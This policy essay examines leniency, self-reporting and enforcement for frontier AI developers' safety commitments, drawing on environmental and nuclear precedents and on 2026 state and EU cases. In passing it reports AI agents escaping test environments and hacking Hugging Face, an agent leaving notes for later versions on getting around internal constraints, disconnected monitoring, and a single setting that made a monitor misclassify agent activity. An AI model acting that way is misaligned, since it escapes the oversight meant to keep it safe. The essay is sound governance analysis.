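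In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations under the policy if regulators had recently inspected them or taken other enforcement measures against them. Facilities with legal immunity for disclosed violations were also more likely to disclose them. Both findings fit the inequality above, in which a firm weighs the consequences of reporting against the chance of getting caught.

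In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), Toffel and Short later found that firms that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves went on to improve their compliance and environmental performance. Regulators also inspected these firms less often, which could have hidden some violations, but the improvement in environmental performance suggests the change was real. However, firms chose whether to disclose, so the ones that came forward may already have been planning to improve.

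Another of their studies, *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), followed industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Facilities were more likely to keep their promises to police themselves when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and when they had made the promise without an explicit threat from the regulator. Facilities with a poor record were less likely to keep their promises. The results support leniency for firms that come forward on their own, but only where inspections continue. A regulator that inspected less often at every firm that disclosed a breach would gradually remove the pressure that made disclosure worthwhile.

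Firms also seem to disclose mainly small violations. In *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico compared self-reported violations with those the EPA had detected, and found that the self-reported ones were typically minor, often failures to file or keep records. Internal audits may turn up more paperwork errors than serious pollution, or firms may be reporting small violations while concealing large ones. We can't tell which from the number of disclosures. An AI regulator that received dozens of notices about late summaries would have the same difficulty telling whether firms were being open or hiding more serious violations.

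### What nuclear inspectors leave to the plant

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) offers a similar bargain for the least serious of its four grades of violation, whether the plant or an inspector finds the problem. The plant must enter the violation in its corrective action programme, a log of problems and repairs, and return to compliance within a reasonable time. The violation must not be wilful, and it generally must not be a repeat caused by a poor earlier repair, although the NRC applies this last condition less strictly to some low-risk findings at reactors.

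If the plant meets the conditions, the NRC records a "non-cited violation" and doesn't ask for a written response. If it doesn't, the NRC normally issues a formal notice, and the plant may have to explain what went wrong and how it will prevent a recurrence. Inspectors usually leave even smaller violations out of their reports, but the plant still has to fix them. The NRC can leave this much to the plants partly because it stations inspectors permanently at every operating nuclear power plant, where they can read the log and look at the equipment.

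Even so, deference failed badly at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Staff recorded deposits of boric acid, which can corrode steel, on the lid of the reactor vessel in 1996, 1998 and 2000, but they never removed them all or found the leak that caused them. In late 2001 the NRC prepared to order a shutdown so that the operator could check for cracks like those found at similar reactors, but then agreed to let the plant run until February 2002. In March, workers discovered that acid had eaten a cavity the size of a football through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining about a centimetre thick still held back the pressurised coolant.

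The NRC fined the operator $5.45 million in 2005, partly for giving it inaccurate information. Staff had logged the deposits for six years, so officials had a written warning without needing a confession or an investigation, but they treated logging the problem as if it were fixing it. A frontier developer could make the same mistake with an internal tracker of safety problems, and a regulator without staff on site would be less likely to notice.

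### Safe harbours for people who test AI systems

California's SB 53 offers developers no comparable discount for reporting their own breaches. The main safe harbour proposed in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) would protect outside researchers and auditors instead. Someone who probes a model for dangerous behaviour may break the company's terms of use, and the company could close their account or sue. The paper recommends that policymakers and developers protect good-faith research and auditing, provided auditors follow established best practices. It also warns that too broad a safe harbour could leave a "liability gap", in which nobody has to answer for harm.

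This proposal could give developers more reason to confess without reducing the penalty for those that do. In the earlier example, a firm facing $50,000 in other costs and a 1% chance of detection would stay silent even under a full amnesty. If outside testers raised that chance to 10%, the same firm would report and pay up to $50,000. Outside testing would help less with breaches that leave no trace in the model, such as a skipped internal review.

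### Whether an AI incident report can be used against the developer

The state AI laws already require developers to report critical safety incidents within days, so the harder decision for a developer is how much to admit. Suppose a model escapes its test environment because staff skipped a safeguard promised in the company's safety framework. In California, an honest report of the escape to the Office of Emergency Services would also provide evidence that the company failed to follow its own framework, which is a separate violation.

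Nothing in SB 53 stops the Attorney General, who enforces the law, from obtaining an incident report and using it as evidence. The law exempts these reports from California's public records act, which keeps them from journalists and competitors but doesn't limit enforcement. American companies, unlike individuals, also have no constitutional privilege against self-incrimination. In private lawsuits, courts generally won't accept a later repair as proof of negligence, but that rule doesn't necessarily cover a report that explains what went wrong.

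European law gives companies somewhat more protection. In competition cases, the EU's Court of Justice has held since 1989 that the European Commission can demand facts and documents but can't force a company to admit an infringement. The same principle may apply to requests under the AI Act, although a list of facts can be nearly as damaging as an admission.

Compulsory reporting doesn't remove the incentive to conceal. Suppose, as in the earlier example of a late notice, that California would discover a hidden incident one time in five, but that it could then fine the developer $1 million for the skipped safeguard and another $1 million for not reporting. Concealment would cost the developer $400,000 on average. If the Attorney General normally sought $600,000 for a skipped safeguard that a developer had reported, the developer would save money by hiding the incident. If the chance of discovery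 were one in fifty, reporting would be cheaper than concealment only if the fine after a report were below $40,000.

Congress chose a different approach for cyberattacks. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 bars federal, state and local authorities from bringing enforcement actions using information obtained solely from a company's report under the Act. The report also can't be used as evidence in court. Authorities can still act on evidence from other sources, much as the FAA can after a pilot reports to NASA. The Act covers only companies that its rules class as critical infrastructure, and doesn't cover AI incidents that aren't cyberattacks.

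A state could adopt the same rule for AI incident reports and add a reduced fine for the underlying breach. It would need to adapt the usual conditions for leniency. Officials would need to see a firm's internal messages to tell an oversight from a risk that a manager had quietly accepted. The reporting period should start when staff have good reason to suspect an incident, as it can in New York. The reduction should depend on proof that the correction worked. States would also have to share records to recognise repeat breaches.

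NASA's promise of anonymity would be harder to copy. NASA can hide one pilot's altitude error among thousands of similar reports, but there are only five or six frontier AI developers, so the details of an unusual incident could reveal the company and perhaps the team. Because removing names would often not be enough, an AI scheme would have to protect reporters mainly by limiting how officials and employers may use a report.

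## How small breaches by AI companies have been handled so far

AI regulators have only case reports on a few lapses at a handful of companies since 2023, whereas the FAA has fifty years of pilots' reports. The cases show how companies and officials behaved, but not what a stricter or gentler response would have achieved, because there is no group of similar companies that authorities treated differently.

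### Promises to the White House

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies promised the White House they would test their models for dangers, protect them from theft and tell the public about their limitations, among other things. The promises were voluntary, and the government attached no penalties. It also set up no way to check whether companies kept their promises, which is the simplest kind of leniency.

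In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) later checked from outside whether companies had kept their promises. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and gave a company a point for each question where documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised. Two researchers separately answered every question for each company and agreed on 76% of the 480 answers. The team settled the rest by discussion. Two people answering at random would have agreed about half the time, so 76% is a modest figure. One reason they disagreed was that the promises were vague. For example, it is hard to say what counts as "empowering trust and safety teams".

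The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple, which had signed a year after the first group, came last with 13%. Results also varied widely between promises:

| Promise | Companies with public evidence of keeping it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 |
| Report what people shouldn't use it for | 15 |
| Share safety information with other companies | 9 |
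| Share safety information with the government | 2 |
| Have testers cover every risk named in the commitments | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect threats from insiders | 1 |
| Support efforts to help citizens understand AI | 0 |

The companies did worst on protecting model weights. They scored 17% on average for that commitment, and 11 of them scored zero.

The scores only partly fit the explanation that companies kept the promises that helped them sell products and neglected the expensive ones that customers couldn't see. All of the companies described their models' abilities, which is also good marketing, but half of them scored zero on paying outsiders to report flaws, which is cheap and public. A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise, because only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company has good reasons not to describe its defences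 against theft. Wang and colleagues scored the companies only once, so their results can't show whether compliance was rising or falling.

### Lapses that nobody punished

Anthropic gave one of the clearest accounts of small breaches when it reported its own. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, the company promised to test its models for dangerous abilities at set intervals and to pause if its safeguards fell behind. When it announced a revised policy in October 2024, it listed several ways it had fallen short of the first version. It had finished one set of tests three days late and had been unclear about where to record changes to its provisional tests. It had also run some tests without standard techniques that might have slightly improved the model's performance.

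Anthropic judged that these breaches had posed minimal risk at most, and said it had used the three extra days to improve the tests. It then tightened its tracking of commitments and lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six.

Anthropic faced no penalty, yet it disclosed its mistakes and responded to them, which gives supporters of leniency a strong example. But Anthropic judged its own lapses, and part of its response was to relax the rule it had broken. Six months may well be the better interval if it prevents rushed testing. The third lapse deserves more attention than the late tests, even though it sounds just as technical, because testers who don't draw out everything a model can do may wrongly conclude that it is safe.

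Late and missing safety reports became a more public problem in 2025. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March and published its first report on the model's safety about three weeks later. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. Elon Musk's xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its report in August. No American law required these reports at the time, so the companies faced only criticism.

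Gallagher describes several similar, later lapses in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written on behalf of the Midas Project, a watchdog group that wants binding standards. In February 2026, Google updated Gemini's "Deep Think" mode, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google's safety framework promised new evaluations after any material increase in performance. A spokesperson first said that the existing evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro applied, then said that additional evaluations had also confirmed that the update was safe. Seven days after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate safety report. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had already been running on this newer model.

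If that is right, the delay was shorter than in 2025 but harder to notice, because people outside Google didn't know in February 2026 that there was a new model to report on. In March 2025, they knew that Gemini 2.5 Pro existed and had no report.

xAI's conduct looks more like shading. The company published a full safety framework in August 2025, six months after its own deadline. The framework barred xAI from deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether models lie under pressure. A week later, according to Gallagher, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%, arguing that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. It later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%.

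A company that wanted to do the minimum would aim for a score one point under the limit. But xAI might also have reached that score by training the model to lie less, which was the purpose of the limit. A single score doesn't show which happened. Similarly, drivers clustered just under a speeding threshold include some who slowed down and some who sped up. The score is also imprecise. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance typically moves a result near 50% by about 1.6 percentage points in either direction, so a model that scored 49% might actually lie slightly more than half the time.

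These cases don't show violations growing steadily. Anthropic improved its record-keeping, xAI got its next reported score under the limit, and Google seems to have been late again. We also can't calculate a violation rate, because watchdogs publicise broken promises but rarely count kept ones. Companies did repeatedly get around rules by reinterpreting or rewriting them.

### When a company rewrites its own rule

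Anthropic made the largest such change in February 2026, when it dropped its commitment to pause development if it couldn't meet its safety thresholds. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who had helped design the original policy, as saying that the policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". If Anthropic had found that a model crossed a threshold, it could have been forced to slow down while its competitors did not. Karnofsky didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments under this pressure.

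His account supports one of the main arguments for leniency. The harsher the consequence of a test result, the more reason staff have to interpret the result favourably, which leaves a regulator who relies on the company's tests with worse information. But competition made the consequence so harsh for Anthropic. If every developer had been bound by the same threshold, a pause would have harmed Anthropic less.

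SB 53 may have given developers a further incentive to promise less, because it holds them to their own published frameworks and fewer promises leave fewer to break. Shortly before the law took effect in January 2026, Anthropic published a separate document to comply with it. Gallagher describes this document as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with no binding safeguards attached to its risk levels, and sees it as an attempt to minimise legal commitments. A more sympathetic explanation is that a company can keep ambitious goals in a voluntary policy only if missing one doesn't lead to a lawsuit. On either view, strictly enforcing rules that companies write for themselves may change what they write as well as what they do.

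### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public allegation that a company had broken SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the company's first model to reach the "High" cybersecurity level in its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. A model at that level could help someone cause significant harm through cyberattacks.

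*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said reaching the High level was enough to trigger this requirement, and that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without the safeguards.

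OpenAI replied that the wording was "ambiguous" and that the Midas Project had misread it. It said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI had stated this interpretation in the safety report it published with GPT-5.3-Codex. The company's tests suggested that the model lacked such autonomy, and its internal Safety Advisory Group agreed. OpenAI therefore said it had complied with its framework and with SB 53.

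OpenAI's defence works only if the framework requires both conditions and the model lacks long-range autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and was relying on substitute tests. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

Several outside readers rejected the claim of ambiguity, including Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, and, according to Gallagher, the writers Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler. None of them can settle what the framework legally requires, and no independent body exists that could have done so before the release. The Midas Project also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear text before releasing the model. This criticism is fair even if OpenAI's interpretation is correct, because nobody has a chance to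 object when a company explains its reading of a safety rule on the day it relies on it.

California's Attorney General could have given an answer. A representative told Nolan that the office was committed to enforcing state law but couldn't comment on investigations, even to confirm or deny one. Ten months later, the office has announced no outcome. It may have investigated and found no violation, or it may still be investigating.

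Prosecutors have good reasons for this silence. An announcement can damage a company that turns out to be innocent, and it can warn a guilty one to prepare its story. But silence leaves other developers unsure whether they may interpret their own frameworks as OpenAI did. The Czech drivers who escaped a ticket heard nothing from the police, and they later sped more than those who were fined. OpenAI knew that the public had noticed its omission, but it had received no official statement that the omission was wrong, and leniency usually depends on such a statement.

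Some of the same critics thought the next problem was more serious. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July, Calvin and the founder of the Midas Project told Fortune (2026) that one of the models involved seemed to have reached "Critical", the highest level in the framework, at which OpenAI must have prescribed safeguards in place before it continues development. This sequence fits the prediction that a tolerated lapse leads to a larger one, but it is weak evidence because the models had become more capable in the meantime, which could have triggered stricter requirements whatever the Attorney General did in February. It is also unclear whether the safeguards in dispute would have prevented the July attack, which involved different models that OpenAI was testing internally.

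### Cure periods in state AI laws

A cure period would have required the state to take a position on GPT-5.3-Codex if it believed there was a violation. Neither SB 53 nor the New York and Illinois laws give developers a cure period for departing from a safety framework. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, has a cure period, but it mainly forbids building or deploying AI for certain harmful purposes, such as encouraging self-harm or unlawfully discriminating.

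Under the Texas law, the attorney general must first send the violator a written notice that identifies the provisions at issue, and can't sue for 60 days. The attorney general can't sue at all if, within that time, the violator fixes the breach, documents how it did so and changes its policies to prevent another. If the violator doesn't do this, the penalty depends on whether it could have:

| Type of violation | Penalty in Texas |
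|---|---|
| Curable, but not cured in time | $10,000 to $12,000 |
| Not curable | $80,000 to $200,000 |
| Continuing | $2,000 to $40,000 a day |

As passed in 2024, Colorado's AI law gave a company a defence if it found the violation itself through user feedback, adversarial testing or an internal review, corrected it, and followed a recognised standard for managing AI risks. This rewarded companies for looking for their own breaches, whereas the Texas law lets them wait for the attorney general to find them.

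Companies can profit by waiting to comply if the law gives them time to fix a violation after they receive a notice. If a law like the one in Texas covered skipped safety tests and treated them as curable, a developer could release its model, wait for a notice and only then run the test. It would pay no penalty even if the state caught every violation. A cure period therefore suits breaches that a company can fully repair afterwards, such as a missing section in a report, but is a poor fit for skipped tests that were meant to inform the decision to release a model. The Texas legislature partly allowed for this by setting much higher penalties for violations that can't be cured.

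The notice may be more useful than the extra time. If California had a similar procedure and thought OpenAI's reading was wrong, the state would have had to tell the company in writing. OpenAI could then have added the safeguards within 60 days. It might instead have tried to cure the violation by rewriting the framework to match its reading, so a cure period for rules that companies write themselves would need to specify that weakening a rule doesn't count as a cure.

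### The European Union's year of good faith

The European Commission was lenient at first and told companies so. It published the Code of Practice on 10 July 2025, only three weeks before developers' duties under the AI Act began. Its *General FAQ* said that signatories might need time to put everything in place, for example the Code's cybersecurity measures. If signatories fell short at first, the AI Office would not necessarily treat this as a breach of their commitments. It would consider them "to act in good faith" and help them adhere to the Code.

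In return for this leniency from the Commission, companies that signed the Code agreed to be transparent about their safety measures. Those that refused could expect more requests for information and for access to their models. The FAQ set no end date for the leniency, but companies could see roughly when it might change, because the Commission would gain its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026.

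Mätzler, whose firm represents AI companies in their dealings with the AI Office, describes the Office's approach during that year as "very cooperative". The Office then sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, only 22 days after its powers took effect. According to Mätzler, the requests show that it expected companies to have used the year to work out which duties applied to them, prepare their documents, appoint a representative and either sign the Code or comply by other means. Companies whose models pose systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties. The Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which let it get information from sources other than the companies.

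By November, the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents, according to a report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The Commission wanted to know how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

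In an open letter described by Uuk, three civil society organisations, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to go beyond questions and use the full range of escalating measures, from evaluating models to fining companies and removing models from the market. They also warned that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, which the EU needs the capacity to verify.

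Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the unit responsible for evaluating models had only 36 staff when the enforcement powers took effect. Divided equally among six frontier developers, that would be six people for each. Most factories get less attention than that from a safety inspector, but each developer can assign far more than six people to a single model.

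The European sequence shows that a regulator can start softly and still become more demanding on time, despite the common worry that officials who begin as advisers will find it hard to act as enforcers. However, the AI Office escalated because a scheduled date had arrived, whereas under responsive regulation escalation depends on each firm's conduct. A scheduled change is more predictable and treats all companies alike, but companies also know how long they can postpone the expensive measures.

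We don't know whether companies did postpone compliance, because the Commission hasn't published which signatories fell short in August 2025 or how many of them had caught up a year later. The attack on Hugging Face happened in July 2026, weeks before the Commission could impose fines. A company facing fines from the start might have secured its test environments sooner, but the timing alone doesn't show this. California already had a law with penalties in force, and the attack still happened.

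### How the American states responded in 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that AI models had broken out of their test environments. These were not minor breaches, but they showed what officials do when an AI law doesn't cover a problem. In *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Pho (2026) explains that California said the attack on Hugging Face didn't meet SB 53's threshold for reporting. California had in effect built leniency into the law's definition of a reportable incident, which includes losing control of a model only if that causes death or bodily injury.

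The attorneys general of 15 other states told Altman in a letter dated 3 August that OpenAI might have violated older laws on consumer protection and data privacy. The letter, published by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) and its partners, cited no AI statute. They asked OpenAI to preserve 11 categories of documents, including any concerns people had raised about the safety of its testing, and demanded that it not punish employees for protected whistleblowing. They also asked it to stop internal tests that prompt models to carry out advanced cyberattacks until it could show that it could run them safely.

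In the letter, the states told the company what it had allegedly done wrong, asked for specific changes and warned of court sanctions if documents went missing. But they set no date for checking whether the tests had stopped, and they had no inspectors to do it.

The attorneys general also argued that OpenAI had missed earlier signs of trouble. Citing press reports, they said that one agent had left notes, apparently for later versions of itself, on how to get around OpenAI's internal constraints, and that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests. If these reports are accurate, a regulator would want to hear about such events early, even though they looked harmless. Because the events injured no one, a rule that required companies to report only visible harm would not have required OpenAI to disclose them.

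Six of the 15 states, along with Arizona and West Virginia, sued OpenAI in October. But many of the claims resemble ones that states had recently settled with Meta (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*), so the lawsuits are not clearly a follow-up to the letter.

On 21 August, OpenAI proposed that California extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Developers would have to monitor these models for serious incidents. Critics saw the proposal as a way for the company to take credit for caution after the fact. It could also be evidence that a company under pressure will support a clear duty that also binds its competitors.

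California escalated faster than the other states. Its Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September, while continuing to monitor the rest of the industry (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of failing to follow its own internal policies and misleading the public about its safeguards. The complaint relies on California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws instead of SB 53.

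In its complaint, the state also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas during the investigation with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If so, the state did roughly what responsive regulation recommends, by asking for cooperation and going to court when it didn't get enough. OpenAI disputes that description. In *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026), a company spokesperson said that OpenAI had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office, and that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem every major AI lab had identified.

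The fines could be small. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 from each of two defendants for each violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the fines would total $400,000, but they could be far higher if it counted each misled customer as a separate violation. The state also wants a court order making OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged violations and change how it tests models. Complying with such an order could cost the company much more than the fines.

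California therefore went from no visible response in February to a major lawsuit in November without publicly warning OpenAI about its reading of the framework or setting a deadline for corrections. Other developers would learn from this that the state reacts strongly to a serious failure, but not how it treats the smaller departures that might come before one.

The investigation has also produced some evidence of how candid OpenAI has been. According to Xinhua, the complaint says that OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but acknowledged more than 80 to investigators. The two counts may use different definitions, and both come from the side that is suing. If they are comparable, the formal investigation brought out about three times as many incidents as voluntary disclosure had, much as American banks reported more bad news to their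 stricter supervisors. The state says that OpenAI still refuses to provide detailed information about all of the incidents, so officials know roughly how many there were but not how serious each one was.

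## How to enforce safety commitments when violations are hard to see

A regulator has to find a violation before it can decide whether to forgive it. Skipped safety tests can be hard to detect because they may leave only a gap in a company's log, whereas an AI agent that breaks into another company's servers leaves traces there.

### Why breaches stay out of sight

SB 53 follows a "trust but verify" approach. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, explains that the law relies on developers to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, because developers have much of the expertise. Government bodies then check the developers' claims, though so far this is the weaker part of the approach. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that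 the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on news reports, whistleblowers' tips and the Attorney General's suspicions.

Each developer also writes the safety framework it has to follow. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Many commitments were so vague that outsiders couldn't tell whether the company had kept them.

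Much of the conduct that safety commitments cover happens before a model is released. Brundage and colleagues note that a developer has many versions of its models, including research models and variants for particular customers. Someone who tests the public version can't tell whether staff tested the version that the company's engineers have been using for two months. Even the company's board may not know. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, observe that directors, senior managers and employees on other projects all depend on the people who carry out the framework. Regulators have few technical staff to check for themselves.

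### Hidden breaches and disputed breaches

If staff skip a test and record it as complete, the regulator needs a way to find out, because clearer wording in the rules wouldn't expose the false record. More inspectors wouldn't have settled the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, however, since it was about what the framework required, not what OpenAI had done.

The two problems can also reinforce each other. If a framework promises tests "as appropriate", a regulator that discovers that a company skipped a test still can't easily prove that the test was required.

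### Lighter treatment for lapses that a company discloses

A regulator could forgive small lapses that a developer promptly reports and fixes, and punish concealed ones heavily. Aviation and environmental regulators already have versions of this policy, but SB 53 does not include one. This policy costs the state little beyond the fines it gives up.

Even waiving the whole penalty won't persuade a developer to report a lapse that is very unlikely to be discovered. If reporting costs $50,000 and the chance of discovery is 1%, the penalty for concealment would have to be at least $5 million. California would therefore need to raise its $1 million maximum penalty or get better at discovering lapses.

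When a company doesn't report a lapse, it may be hard to prove that it was hiding the lapse and not just slow to notice it. A short reporting deadline would help. If developers had to report a missed commitment within five working days after staff had good reason to suspect it, a dated internal message could show that the company had chosen to stay silent.

### A running record that triggers a review

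A regulator that forgives individual lapses should still record them. Each entry could list the duty, the delay, the cause and who found the lapse. The regulator could then open a review once a developer's total over two years reaches a limit, as in the earlier example based on Radner's review strategies. If six developers each had 20 checkable items per quarter and lapsed on 5% of them, the record would gain about 24 entries a year. One official could maintain it for California, New York, Illinois and the EU if they agreed to share information.

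From January 2027, according to ZwillGen, California state agencies must publish information each year on critical safety incidents and reports from employees. This will provide some of the necessary data, but the agencies must anonymise and combine it, so the regulator would need its own version with the companies' names.

A simple count of lapses would penalise candour, because a developer that reported 12 would look worse than one that reported two and hid ten. Recording who found each lapse would reduce this problem. If independent checks find eight lapses and the developer had already reported six of them, it probably reports about three quarters of its lapses. If it had reported only one of the eight, the regulator should expect to find many more. An estimate based on eight lapses is rough, but a low reporting rate could be a reason for a review even when the total is small.

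### Checks at unpredictable times

When inspection dates are fixed, a company knows when it needs to behave well. Homewood and colleagues use the term "review-time behavior" for staff temporarily changing their practices around an expected review. Brundage and colleagues recommend randomly sampling logs at the highest levels of auditing to detect selective disclosure, along with unannounced inspections.

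Suppose a developer must run 200 safety checks a year and skips ten of them. If officials randomly choose 20 checks and ask for the full records, they will pick at least one of the skipped checks about 66% of the time. If they always examine the same 20, the developer can complete those and skip others without being caught. A random audit adds little work for the developer, which only has to retrieve 20 sets of records at short notice.

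But if the developer skips only one check, the same sample has a 10% chance of including it, and that check might be the one that matters most. Regulators should therefore examine the decisive tests before every major release and use random checks for the rest. Homewood and colleagues point out that tying a review to a release makes staff most careful when the risk is highest. Companies will probably resist such reviews because they can delay a release.

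### Outside reviews and graded audits

In a compliance review, an outsider checks whether a company follows its safety framework, not whether the framework is good enough. Homewood and colleagues suggest first breaking each commitment into controls that a reviewer can mark as present or absent. For example, if a company promises to keep a safety assessment accurate after release, the reviewer could check whether two named employees are responsible for it, whether the company reviews threats every quarter and whether it holds a meeting after each release.

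What Illinois's yearly audits reveal will depend on how much the auditors can see. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels:

| Level | Duration and access | Rough cost | What auditors could detect | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months; testing of one system and a limited set of documents | $300,000 to $600,000 | Glaring gaps in documents and basic failures of safeguards | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
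| 2 | Months; internal records, samples of logs and staff interviews | $1 million or more | Negligence and selective reporting of good results | Problems outside the samples; long-running concealment |
| 3 | Several years; full access to models, staff and decisions | Several million dollars a year | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Extremely sophisticated deception |
| 4 | Continuous; hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

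They recommend level 1 for frontier AI generally and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, they judged levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible. An Illinois audit at level 1 would therefore be a poor way to catch a company that falsified its records, even with a competent and honest auditor.

Audits also create security risks because outsiders see sensitive information. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Companies can reduce the risk by tracking which files auditors open and keeping the most sensitive documents in a secure room.

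More fundamentally, auditors may go easy on large clients to keep their business. Brundage and colleagues propose waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies, a body that supervises the auditors and, at level 3, having someone other than the audited company pay the auditor. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), one newly signed state law creates a registry of AI auditors with independence standards, and another sets up a framework for independent verification organisations. California could go further by choosing each developer's auditor from the registry.

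Governor Newsom's November 2026 recommendations would require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January.

### Assessors who work inside the company

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving independent evaluators about the same access as a developer's own safety researchers, usually at the developer's offices. The evaluators would work there continuously and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. The developer could remove sensitive details from the reports, but not unfavourable findings.

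Early trials suggest that this can uncover problems that wouldn't show up in documents. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. METR found that changing a single setting caused the software to misclassify the agents' activity, which made them much less likely to be monitored. The later investigation of the Hugging Face attack was more constrained. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and couldn't query the model involved.

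The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host embedded evaluators. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would similarly place government evaluators inside AI companies.

Developers would have to supervise the evaluators and protect trade secrets. Few organisations can do this work, and taking it on might force them to cut back on testing models before release. A voluntary scheme could also penalise the companies that cooperate, since a developer that lets evaluators in risks embarrassment and lawsuits, while one that refuses keeps its problems private. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge this danger and mention exit clauses that would let a developer withdraw before publication, but such clauses would also let it withhold the most important findings. Requiring every frontier developer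 to host evaluators would be better, because none could then gain by refusing.

Someone also has to act on what the assessors find, or their reports will do no more good than the warnings logged at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant. Charnock and colleagues recommend taking serious or unresolved concerns to the company's board or another oversight body and, if that fails, eventually to a government body.

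### Protected channels for staff

An engineer may know about a skipped test months before any auditor does. SB 53 requires large developers to tell employees about their rights, provide an anonymous reporting channel and update those who use it (Data Privacy and Security Insider, 2025). But late amendments narrowed the law's protections, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). An analysis by the California State Assembly says the changes removed contractors from those protections, although contractors may run some of the important tests.

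Homewood and colleagues say employees may stay silent even with an outside reviewer because they fear retaliation, doubt that anything will change, worry about breaking a confidentiality agreement or want to protect their pay. A good reporting channel would therefore cover contractors, protect conversations with authorised auditors and tell people what happened after they reported. Brundage and colleagues suggest rewarding whistleblowers. A reward of a tenth of the fine for one violation of SB 53 would be at most $100,000, which may not persuade someone with valuable shares in the company.

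Rewards for reporting violations could encourage false accusations, or tempt employees to wait and report problems to the regulator instead of telling a manager who could fix them at once. The regulator could pay only when records or other witnesses confirm the report, and pay no less to someone who had raised the problem internally first. It would still need staff to investigate reports that turned out to be wrong.

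### Clearer promises, read against the company that wrote them

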